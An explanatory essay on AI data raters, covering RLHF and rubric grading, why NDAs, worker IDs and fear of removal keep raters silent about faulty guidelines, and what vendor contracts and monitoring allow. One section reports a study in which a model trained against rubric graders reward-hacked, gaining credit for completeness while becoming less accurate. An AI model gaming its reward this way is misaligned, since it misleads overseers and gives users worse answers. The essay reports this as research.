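# Nondisclosure agreements, worker anonymity and what AI raters can tell the labs

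## How a rating reaches an AI lab and what it leaves out

AI labs, the companies that develop language models, train and test those models partly on human judgement. Raters are paid to read what a model has written and choose the better of two answers, score an answer against a list, correct its mistakes or write a good answer themselves. (The wider term "data worker" also covers people who label images or moderate social media.) The lab sets or approves the guidelines, the written rules for judging an output, but most raters work for a vendor, which is an outsourcing firm or online platform that hires them and sells their work to the lab. Vendors can also get workers through staffing firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, counted at least seven staffing firms that supply workers to one vendor, GlobalLogic.

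Raters are often among the first people to read a new model's output, and they apply the lab's rules to it case by case, so they are well placed to notice that a rule is wrong or that a model does something dangerous. Three things may stop them from telling the lab. Many have signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a worker to reveal specified information. Many appear to the lab only as a worker ID, a code attached to their ratings. And many fear removal, which can mean dismissal, suspension, a deactivated account or the loss of a project. It is one question how far these barriers keep labs from hearing what raters notice, and another whether that makes the models worse, since a lab that never hears from its raters may still find the same faults through its own tests.

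### One comparison, from the guidelines to the model

Raters owe much of their importance to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. It then collects human preferences between answers and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, it adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is used in place of the raters because no workforce could read every answer training produces. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, alongside training on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

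NVIDIA, which develops language models as well as chips, has published the guidelines and data from one rating project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took prompts that people had typed into chatbots, used different models to generate two answers to each, and screened out material that looked unsafe. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and a firm called Translated supplied those for tasks in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

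A rater first checks whether the guidelines give a reason to skip the task, including personal data in the text, a request for medical or legal advice, or unsafe content. If the rater ticks any of these reasons, the task ends and nobody rates it. Otherwise, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales, including correctness and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The rater then compares the two answers by picking one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", and justifies the choice in a sentence or two.

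Three to five raters judged each pair independently. NVIDIA discarded the pair if any rater chose "Neither response is valid". For the remaining pairs, it kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number between −3 and 3. Just over 40,000 pairs remained. NVIDIA trained reward models on them, excluding ties, and used the best of these models for RLHF.

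A developer can be so far removed from its raters that it has to infer from their ratings how its vendor instructed them. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI's raters tended to give firm preferences, while Translated's tended to give slight ones, and they suggest two possible reasons. Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to commit themselves, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

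Many projects also set an average estimated time (AET), the time a lab or vendor expects a rater to spend on a task, which is often used to measure performance or set pay. Some platforms enforce a time limit directly. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes a timer on Scale AI's Remotasks platform that apparently returned unfinished tasks to the pool for someone else to claim. Many projects also mix unmarked quality-control tasks with pre-set answers into the ordinary work so that the vendor can score raters.

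Whether a quality-control task measures quality depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply independent evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true. Or they may hold some authority over the system, as a representative sample of the public. Checking raters against the designers' answers suits the first role, in which designers can overrule a rater they think mistaken without hesitation. If raters are meant to supply independent evidence, the same check can penalise a rater who noticed something the designers missed.

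### Rubrics and AI graders

Side-by-side comparison is still common. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and asks raters to rank the results. But much of the newer demand is for professionals who write or apply rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that breaks an overall judgement of quality into separate points that a grader can check. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. HealthBench, a test of how models handle medical conversations, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

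Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a vendor in this market, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. The contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at jobs such as drafting a legal brief. The work can pay well, but it is insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour or more, and Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, found platforms still recruiting at $100 or more in late November. A screenwriter named Fowler, whose essay Longreads (2026) excerpted, was typing rubrics into an online spreadsheet this spring. Between February and April, four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects.

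Once a rubric exists, an AI grader can apply it in place of a person. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward is calculated. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and the grader decides whether it applies to the answer. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns by showing the merits and avoiding the faults. Suppose a rubric has two merits, worth 5 and 3, and one fault, worth −2. An answer that shows the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Training then pushes the model towards answers with higher rewards.

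AI grading is very cheap. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), grading for 50 training steps cost about $12, using criteria that experts had curated. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also used models to write the criteria, turning reference answers into lists of 7 to 20 items to avoid the cost of human annotation. Chen and colleagues see that cost as the main limit on expert-written rubrics and the direct motive for automating them.

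AI graders have removed the need for a human opinion on every answer, but there is still a market for human work. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants an office in Asia, partly to serve Chinese developers. AI graders have also changed where human errors do damage. A careless comparison is one noisy item among tens of thousands, and other raters may outvote it, but a bad criterion affects every answer the grader scores against it.

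Mahmoud and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when the grader is good. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. Under the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, from 39% early in the medical training to 65% by the end. Under the strong grader, the medical figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Yet AI judges working without the rubric still preferred the model from before this training, while judges using the rubric preferred the trained one. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric gave credit for completeness but did not cover important failures. The rubrics came from a largely automated collection and the evidence on causes is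 correlational, so the experiment does not show whether a human rater would have spotted this gap. It does suggest that someone needs to look for such gaps, because a better grader did not close this one.

### What a rater cannot put on the form

When a rater thinks both answers in a pair are dangerous, a preference between them carries no information about how bad they both are. In the usual mathematical form of a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score of an answer and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so the prediction would be the same if both scores fell by ten points. On NVIDIA's form, the closest a rater can come to reporting that both answers are dangerous is to choose the seventh option, which deletes the pair. This is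 a sensible way to get clean data, but the reward model then learns nothing from the answers the rater objected to most. Rubrics do better because a criterion with a negative weight can mark down both answers, but only if someone thought of the fault beforehand.

A rater who follows a guideline they think is wrong appears to agree with it, while one who departs from it appears careless and may fail a quality-control task or have the rating removed as an outlier. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among raters (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and attribute it partly to removing outliers and disputed pairs. Such agreement is weak evidence that the rules were good. Raters have some room to object in the comment boxes, and NVIDIA did analyse the short justifications. But under the guidelines each comment is meant to defend a score, and the longer one has to open with a prescribed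 sentence and avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". Raters who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they were frustrated that they couldn't give the nuanced feedback that could improve a tool.

Raters have slightly more opportunity to report that they are not competent to judge a task. NVIDIA's raters could skip a task that needed coding skills or a language outside their assignment. But the list has no flag for a chemistry question that a rater cannot follow, and raters will usually give an answer if the form requires one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they hold no real opinion. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Vague questions can produce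 inconsistent ratings too, even from competent raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that shift ratings, and a lab cannot tell from the number alone which of them affected it.

### Four kinds of message and three routes

Besides giving a rating, a rater might want to report a faulty guideline, a harmful output, a limit of their own competence, or poor working conditions. Who needs to hear the report depends on the problem. Normally only the lab can change a guideline. The lab should hear about a harmful output first, but a regulator or the public may need to know if the lab does nothing. A vendor can give a task to someone better qualified, although the rater who asks for that may give up paid work. Working conditions can concern the lab as well as the worker and the vendor, because an AET that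 is too short to check a fact affects the data the lab buys.

Raters can report a problem to the vendor or the lab. On the NVIDIA project, the vendor, Scale AI, offered support staff, moderated discussion channels and a hotline for anonymous reports. Scale AI ran all of these, so someone would still have had to forward a complaint about NVIDIA's rules to NVIDIA. Raters can also talk to other raters or a union, and find out whether others have met the same fault. If they go to the press, researchers, regulators, legislators or courts, the lab may hear about the problem through a news story.

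An NDA mainly stops raters from talking to people outside the project. It usually leaves them free to write to a supervisor, though some agreements also restrict talk among colleagues. Anonymity mainly limits what the lab can learn from raters. A lab that sees only a code cannot ask the rater what a strange rating meant, or learn that the rater is a nurse. Gill described raters as "little more than employee ID numbers". The code also gives raters little protection, because the vendor generally knows whose it is and can remove them. Fear of removal discourages raters from speaking to anyone, inside or outside the project, since the vendor can cut off their work no matter whom they told.

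| Barrier | Inward: vendor or lab | Sideways: other raters or a union | Outward: press, researchers, authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Usually leaves it open | Narrows it where the contract covers colleagues | Main effect: closes much of it |
| Anonymity behind a worker ID | Main effect: the lab cannot reply or judge expertise | Can make colleagues harder to find | Little direct effect |
| Fear of removal | Discourages complaints and admissions of doubt | Discourages open discussion and organising | Discourages disclosure, even where the law allows it |

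## Why a rater who sees a fault may say nothing

A rater who thinks a guideline is wrong can usually still write to a supervisor, because an NDA normally allows this. Economists and management researchers have spent decades studying whether workers in ordinary workplaces speak up, and much of their work suggests that the rater will keep quiet. Some of it applies poorly to raters, though, because it concerns people who had steady jobs and knew their bosses.

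### Leaving or complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave ("exit") or complain and try to put things right ("voice"). Managers can tell from departures that something is wrong, but have little idea what. They learn the detail from complaints, but complaining takes time and can bring reprisals. Hirschman's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Exit and Voice* (2018), adds that for much of history most people have done neither.

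When a rater leaves, the lab learns almost nothing, because turnover is so high that someone who quits over a bad guideline looks the same as everyone else who quits. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 data annotators in India, 10 people who run or manage annotation projects, and 12 practitioners who rely on the data. The managers said annotators typically stay for 12 to 18 months.

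A threat to leave can give a complaint more force, but mainly when it comes from an important customer or a large group, and one rater among thousands is neither. Hirschman thought loyalty could make people stay and complain, but raters' short contracts give them little reason to feel loyal. Later game-theoretic versions of his theory link influence to being able to leave easily, while *Taking Voice Seriously* replies that people with nowhere else to go may have more reason to organise.

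Raters have to find each other before they can organise. Hirschman separates vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, from horizontal voice, the grumbling and comparing of notes among equals. Horizontal voice usually has to come first. It also has some effect by itself, since managers tend to notice the mood of the people around them. A lab whose raters work remotely for another company is much less likely to overhear them. Even raters who find each other face a free-rider problem. A corrected guideline helps everyone on the project, so each rater can leave the complaining to someone else.

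### When a whole workforce keeps quiet

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) asks why employees in many organisations collectively withhold information about problems. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account by Morrison and Milliken, starts with the managers. Managers dislike criticism and tend to find it less accurate when it comes from subordinates. Some also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore give employees few ways to comment and react badly to the comments they get. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. The managers may then mistake their silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken expect this silence to be worse in firms that have many layers of hierarchy or compete on low cost.

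Outsourced data work often has both layers of oversight and cost pressure. At the Indian firms that Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan studied, an analyst, a senior analyst and a project manager checked the work before it went to the client. The client heard only about problems that the annotators, analysts and team leads could not settle themselves. One annotator described a client who rejected his team's work because it had not separated dry grass from gravel, though the original guideline had not asked for this. He pointed out that the distinction sometimes made no difference, because if there was a fence in the picture, a self-driving car would keep its distance from the fence and never reach the grass. His superiors put the objection down to laziness. The client did act on another annotator's suggestion about the software, adding a magnifying-glass icon.

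Buyers distrust the workers too. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had posted data tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most had only a vague idea of who did the work, and one described the workers as "strangers on the platform". They worried a great deal about "bad actors" who click through tasks for the money, but if the data looked good, they did not ask who had produced it. Both studies are only partly relevant to chatbot rating, because most of the Indian annotators labelled images for the car industry and 38 of the 52 buyers wanted data for research, not for a product.

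Morrison and Milliken, however, think a shared belief that speaking up is risky spreads most easily among colleagues who talk often, depend on each other and stay for years. Remote raters on short contracts may be slower to pick up such a belief, but they will also be slower to discover that others have noticed the same fault.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, and 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Once is a low bar for people who had been in their jobs for four years on average, and about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another quarter or so could speak only to certain people or about certain things, usually a specific task rather than how the organisation worked. The reason they gave most often for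 staying silent was fear of getting a bad name and damaging relationships. A rater whom the lab knows only by a code has no relationship with the lab to damage, but she can lose her work.

*Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence* found that employees' silence was associated with supervisors' and top managers' attitudes and with opportunities to communicate. This fits the theory, although silence might also affect managers' attitudes.

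### One rater's sum

The individual choice fits into one line. A rater who thinks only of herself speaks if

p·b > q·L + c

where p is the chance that her message leads to a fix, b is what the fix is worth to her, q is the chance that she loses her work for sending it, L is what that loss would cost her, and c is the effort of writing.

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A rater earns $15 an hour, works 29 hours a week and would need eight weeks to find other work, so being removed would cost her 15 × 29 × 8 = $3,480. If complaining carries a 2% risk of removal, its expected cost is about $70, plus $7.50 for the half hour she spends writing the complaint, or about $77 in total. Suppose the bad guideline causes rework, and a fix would save her 20 hours, worth $300. If the chance of a fix is 10%, the expected benefit of complaining is only $30, so she says nothing. She would speak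 if the chance of a fix rose above 26%, or if the risk of removal fell below about 0.65%.

Most of the benefit of a better guideline goes to the model's users, and the calculation leaves that out. A little concern for them is enough to change the answer. Suppose the fix is worth $10,000 to users and the rater gives their benefit one-twentieth of the weight she gives her own. That adds $500 to b and raises the left-hand side to $80, so she speaks. The prediction of silence therefore depends heavily on the assumption that raters are self-interested, and Hirschman doubted that people complain only for personal gain. A nurse who sees a model recommend a fatal dose may report it without calculating whether it benefits her.

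b also depends on what the message is about. Better pay or a working tool benefits the rater directly, while a report of a harmful output mostly benefits strangers. If she admits that she cannot judge a task, she may lose it, so b can be negative. If the theory is right, raters should report a larger share of the pay and tool problems they notice than of the harmful outputs or the limits of their own judgment.

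In the inequality, fear concerns q and L, while futility concerns p. If p is zero, the rater stays silent even in a perfectly secure job, because writing still takes effort. A ban on retaliation would therefore do little to encourage a rater who thinks nobody reads the messages. CIPD's *Employee voice*, from the British professional body for human resources, mentions research claiming that futility inhibits people more than fear does. Among the 40 employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, the belief that speaking up would change nothing was the third most common reason for silence, according to an excerpt in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*.

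The rater's decision depends on what she believes p and q to be, and she may be wrong. Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who criticises a policy and later misses a promotion for some other reason, which colleagues take as a warning against speaking up. A rater who sees a colleague vanish from a project without explanation can make the same mistake. She may also stay silent without calculating at all. Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, question the usual assumption that silence comes from deliberately weighing risks against results. If silence is partly habit, a safer channel may take a long time to change anything.

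### How many complaints arrive

Suppose a complaint has to go through a team lead, the vendor's project manager and the lab's contact with the vendor, and each passes on half of what they receive. Then 12.5% of complaints (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get through. The 10% chance of a fix in the rater's calculation therefore looks optimistic, because the lab would have to act on four out of every five complaints that got through.

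A lab needs only one complaint to learn of a fault. Suppose 100 raters meet the same fault, each has a 5% chance of reporting it, and each report has a 12.5% chance of reaching the lab. The chance that a given rater's complaint reaches the lab is then 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.00625. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one complaint arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.00625)^100, or about 47%. With 1,000 raters it is more than 99%, so on these assumptions a large workforce makes up for low reporting rates and lost complaints.

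But complaints about one guideline probably go to the same project manager, and she is likely to treat them alike. Suppose she forwards all of them or none, with equal probability, while the other two people still decide case by case. The probability that at least one complaint from 100 raters gets past all three people falls to 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)^100], or about 36%. If each of the three makes one decision for all the complaints, it falls to about 12%.

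| Who decides | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers judge each complaint separately | 47% | 99.8% |
| The vendor's project manager makes one decision for all | 36% | 50% |
| Each layer makes one decision for all | 12.4% | 12.5% |

If one person decides for everybody, hiring more raters cannot raise the probability of receiving any complaints above the chance that this person says yes. The average number of complaints is the same in all three rows, but when raters share a decision, the complaints arrive together or not at all.

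This affects how much a lab should infer from silence. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a guideline is faulty, and that raters would complain only about a faulty one. With 100 raters and one shared decision at the vendor, hearing nothing should lower its estimate only to about 14%. A lab that took the silence as proof that the guideline was sound would make the mistake Morrison and Milliken describe.

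The vendor's involvement does not make any of this inevitable. Hirschman points out that independent firms often consult each other closely, and that hierarchies inside a single firm also produce concealment. If a lab hired its raters directly, their complaints would pass through fewer people, but one manager could still hold them all back.

### A wrong rule that looks like good data

Silence would matter less if the ratings themselves revealed a bad rule. They may not, Prendergast (1993) argues in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, because workers gain by agreeing with their supervisor when a firm judges performance subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who wants to know some number. An employee can work to estimate it, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close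 to her estimate or to those of other employees. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks, which is no use to the boss. Prendergast shows that a firm may even do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

Buyers of data work use both standards. Some of the people Rothschild and colleagues interviewed checked workers' answers against their own, and others rejected answers that differed from the majority's. Unmarked quality-control tasks make it harder for a rater to aim at the boss's answer, but she can learn how the boss thinks from the guidelines. Overcoming Bias makes a similar objection to the model, that real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men make their opinions known, whereas a boss in the model should hide them. A lab that wants raters to extend its designers' judgement to new cases has good reason to make its opinions known. It is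 then paying raters to conform, which works well unless the designers are wrong about something.

Suppose one wrong rule governs 5% of the items, the quality-control answers follow it, and raters need 97% to stay on the project. A rater who follows the rule and never makes a slip scores 100%, while an equally careful rater who gives the right answers instead scores about 95% and falls below the cutoff.

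| Rater | Quality-control score | Share of items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her own judgement | 95% | 100% |
| Follows the guidelines | 100% | 95% |

A rater who is always right fails the control tasks, while one who repeats the lab's mistake gets a perfect score. The first rater may pass for a while by chance. If the vendor scores her on 100 randomly chosen control tasks, she passes only if three or fewer fall under the wrong rule, which has about a 26% chance of happening. Her chance of passing five such rounds in a row is about 0.1%. Eventually she either leaves or learns to give the expected answer, and agreement among the remaining raters rises towards 100%.

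Having several people rate each item does not help much. If one rater in ten ignores the mistaken rule and three raters judge each item, those who ignore it are in the majority on only about 3% of the affected items.

A lab could still find the fault in its own records by comparing failures by control task rather than by rater. If raters with otherwise clean records keep missing the same few tasks, the answer key for those tasks is probably wrong. This works best with new raters, who have not yet learned which answers are marked correct.

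Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the market corrects the problem because firms that reward yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. That could happen to a lab if its customers noticed the bad answers and could get better ones elsewhere. It is less likely when a fault makes a small share of answers slightly worse, or when rival labs use similar rules.

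### What anonymity gives and takes away

Anonymity protects a rater who complains, but it also makes her complaint easier to ignore. She is less likely to be removed if nobody can tell who sent the message, so Morrison and Milliken advise organisations to set up formal ways of speaking anonymously. But the reader cannot ask her exactly what she saw or find out whether she knows the subject, and may suspect her of exaggerating. CIPD warns that people sometimes anonymously express stronger versions of their feelings than they would defend under their own names.

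The inequality shows how these effects trade off. In the example above, suppose anonymity cuts the risk of removal from 2% to 0.2%. The cost of speaking then falls from about $77 to about $14.50, and the rater speaks if the chance of a fix is above roughly 5%. Without anonymity the chance of a fix was 10%, so anonymity gets her to speak as long as it does not cut that chance by more than about half.

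A worker ID hides raters from the lab but not from the vendor, so it tends to give them the drawbacks of anonymity without the protection. Rothschild and colleagues add that workers have to flag problems digitally, often through a third-party platform, to someone with far more power than they have. Raters would be better off if the lab could reply to the person behind the ID and the vendor could not see who had complained. This would require only a message box that the vendor does not run, and raters would not have to give their names.

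### Other ways to find a fault

Labs also learn of faults from users who complain about bad answers, auditors who test models and outside experts who review them. Mahmoud and colleagues found the gap in their rubrics without hearing from any rater.

The better these other checks are, the less the raters' silence matters. Suppose the checks catch 90% of faults, and whether raters report a fault is independent of whether the checks catch it. Raising the chance of hearing from raters from 12% to 47% would then cut the share of faults that the lab misses from 8.8% to 5.3%. If the checks catch only half of faults, the same improvement would cut that share from 44% to about 27%. Independence is a doubtful assumption here as well. An expert who reviews answers against the faulty guideline will approve the same mistakes as the raters. A user can tell that an answer is bad but not which rule produced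 it, and usually sees it only after release.

Many complaints are also unsound. Raters misread guidelines, object to rules that exist for good reasons, or want an easier task, so a chain that stops most complaints may be working well. Suppose 10 complaints in 100 are sound, and each of three layers passes on 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest. About seven sound complaints reach the lab and almost no unsound ones. The chain in the dry-grass case does not seem to have worked this way. The annotator gave a reason that an engineer could have checked, but the people above him judged his motives instead.

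### What would count against the theory

The inequality has five adjustable quantities, so it can explain almost any behaviour after the event. A fair test therefore has to fix the conditions in advance. A lab could plant a wrong rule in a guideline, then count how many raters reported it and how many of those reports reached the lab. If most raters reported the rule and their reports arrived, the theory would be wrong about raters, even if it describes offices well.

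Comparing groups of raters would help to separate the causes. If raters with secure jobs report no more faults than raters on the same work whom the vendor can remove without notice, fear of removal does not explain the silence. If new raters follow a faulty answer key as closely as experienced ones do, raters are not learning to conform from being scored.

The models might be no worse even if raters can report very few of the faults they see. A lab could test this by letting its raters report faults to it directly and comparing their reports with the faults it already knows about. If the reports contained nothing new, their silence would be a problem only for the raters themselves.

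## What the confidentiality agreements and worker-ID systems say

In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) found that content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had signed confidentiality agreements but never got copies, so they had to remember or guess what the agreements forbade. The researchers helped five of them ask for their papers, and know of no earlier study that systematically examined such workers' contracts. Moderators check social media posts and do not usually rate chatbots, but they work for the same kind of vendor as AI raters.

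### How five moderators asked for their contracts

The moderators used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. Because the moderators worked in Africa, they had to argue that the law applied to their employers. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, while Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in the Netherlands. Both firms first replied that Kenyan law governed the matter, but sent at least some documents once the moderators insisted. The firms were responding to letters rather than a court order, so their replies do not settle whether the moderators' legal argument is right.

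| Moderator | Employer | Employment papers returned | NDA returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | No |
| 2 | Teleperformance | No contract | No |
| 3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | No |
| 4 | Sama | Contract and offer letter | Yes, complete only after a second request |
| 5 | Sama | Contract | Yes |

The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance offered its three former employees a link to their payslips, but two could no longer log in and the third could not download anything. It told one of the three that it had deleted performance reviews, attendance records and computer logs. It sent no NDA, so what its moderators had agreed to keep secret remains unknown.

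Sama sent four folders of documents to each of its two moderators, but one copy of the NDA lacked its second page. The missing page contained clauses 4 to 11 of the agreement's 17 clauses, including those on how long the confidentiality duty lasts and what the company can ask a court to do.

### What Sama's agreement covers

Sama calls the agreement a "mutual" NDA. Clause 1 defines confidential information to include information about employees, personal data and anything related to the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that a moderator may not reveal her own hours, tasks or performance standards, which people compare when they form a union. The duty lasts five years after the job ends under clause 6, although the moderators' first contracts ran for only one year. Clause 7 allows Sama to seek money as well as an injunction, a court order to stop talking.

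Five of the seven authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, and they see the agreement as a way of controlling workers. They describe only these three clauses in detail, so the other 14 may include an exception for lawyers, unions or public authorities. Even if they don't, the law may override parts of the agreement.

Suppose a moderator thinks a guideline from Meta, one of Sama's clients, is wrong. On an ordinary reading, the NDA lets her tell Sama, because she would reveal nothing Sama does not already know. Writing to Meta would be riskier, even if Meta wrote the guideline, because her agreement is with Sama and a complaint about how the rule works in practice would probably contain information about Sama's operations.

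The employment contracts help explain, more than the NDA does, why she might not tell Sama either. One Sama moderator's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for one week, then extended for three months. A Teleperformance moderator had six months' probation, during which the firm could dismiss them with 15 days' notice. One of the five explained that with renewal always in doubt, raising concerns carried no weight and risked the job. An employer with contracts like these can punish a complaint by letting the contract run out, even without a confidentiality clause.

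The contracts also gave moderators little basis for objecting that a task was outside their job. Teleperformance hired two moderators as customer service representatives and kept the right to change their duties. Sama gave another moderator a job description that didn't include the words "content moderation".

### The rules on rating platforms

Chatbot raters who work through online platforms face similar restrictions, usually in the terms they accept when they sign up. Scale AI, the vendor that supplied many of NVIDIA's raters, runs several such platforms, including Outlier and Remotasks. Scale AI's *Community Guidelines* forbid sharing project information, including task instructions, links and screenshots, with any third party "or other taskers". Raters may discuss Outlier projects only in approved channels. They may not print the material, email it to themselves or keep records of it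 outside Outlier's systems. Under Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale AI's platforms, a rater who breaks the rules may lose her tasks or her account.

These rules allow raters to report problems to the vendor through approved channels, but they do not clearly allow reports to the lab. A rater who emailed an engineer at the lab about a bad guideline would be discussing the project outside those channels, even if the engineer had written the guideline. A contract can therefore let raters complain to the vendor but not to the lab, in which case their complaints reach the lab only if the vendor forwards them.

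The ban on keeping records weakens the complaints that do reach the labs. To show that a guideline produces bad answers, a rater needs the guideline, the prompt and the answer, but she isn't allowed to keep any of them. She may also lose her own messages if the vendor removes her. Under the undated terms of Figure Eight, a data-labelling platform, the company could cancel a worker's access "at any time for any reason", subject to a dispute procedure, and the worker then lost all data, messages and files on the site.

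Remotasks' *Community Guidelines* are less strict and promise raters notice, when feasible, of changes that affect their work, pay or account status. But Scale AI keeps the right to act immediately on policy violations and security risks, and sending a colleague a screenshot of a questionable guideline would be a policy violation.

Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* lets the customer bar particular people from future projects at its sole discretion. HumanSignal, an annotation platform, licenses contractors to use its materials only for performing tasks. If those materials include the guidelines, a contractor who copied a guideline into a letter to a newspaper could breach the licence even without an NDA.

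*Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous website for AI contractors by RBUS, collects stricter clauses. Its makers reviewed dozens of agreements but do not name the platforms. Some of the NDAs cover the terms of the contract itself, with an exception only for advisers or none at all, so a rater could not ask colleagues what a clause means. Some confidentiality duties have no time limit. Some contractors agree in advance that any breach causes "irreparable harm", which makes it easier for the company to get an injunction. Because the makers chose clauses that worried them, the collection shows that such clauses exist but not how common they are.

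Under Outlier's terms for Americans, disputes go to private arbitration and raters give up the right to join a class action, according to *Is Outlier AI a scam*, an article by the privacy company DeleteMe. Raters also agree to cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to claims, possibly including claims over breached confidentiality. These terms don't forbid raters from reporting faults, but arbitration usually doesn't put guidelines and internal messages on the public record, as a lawsuit can. DeleteMe also reports a class action against Scale AI over pay, employment status and distressing content, so the waiver has not kept every dispute out of court.

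The table gives an ordinary reading of the main clauses and leaves aside any law that overrides them.

| Clause | Report to the vendor | Report straight to the lab | Talk with other raters | Report to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all company information is confidential (Sama) | Allowed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Forbidden |
| Project talk only in approved channels (Scale AI) | Allowed in those channels | Forbidden unless the lab is in them | Allowed only in those channels | Forbidden |
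| No records outside the vendor's systems (Scale AI) | Allowed, but the rater has no copy | Harder to support with evidence | Harder to support with evidence | Harder to support with evidence |
| The contract's own terms are confidential (in RBUS's collection) | Allowed | Allowed if it leaves out the terms | Forbidden about the terms | Forbidden about the terms |
| Arbitration and no class actions (Outlier, US) | No effect | No effect | Hinders joint claims | Keeps most disputes out of court |
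| Access may end at any time (Figure Eight) | Risky | Risky | Risky | Risky |

Nothing in the table except the last row stops a rater from telling the vendor that a guideline is wrong. If raters rarely do so, the wording of their NDAs is probably not the main reason, though a rater who has never seen her NDA may not know that it allows this.

### What the vendor, the lab and the rater know about each other

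Labs can buy ratings without learning who produced them. Scale AI mentions in its customer agreement that "Remote Workers" may perform part of the service.

The vendor knows far more about raters. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to collect a rater's name, address, education and government ID, along with selfies that it or a contractor uses to measure her face. It may repeat the face check at regular intervals, and it keeps the results for up to two years after she last uses the service. It also records which tasks she does and which device she uses. Scale AI may also collect task-related content she publishes on other platforms, which could include posts on public forums where raters compare notes.

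*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice that allows Scale AI to capture a rater's screen about once a minute on some projects. Someone who worked 29 hours a week at that rate would generate about 1,740 images a week. The images can include other browser tabs and notifications, so a message from a journalist or a union organiser could appear in one. Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It may suspend an account or withhold pay after an automated detection, in severe cases based on a single image. Raters can refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on that project.

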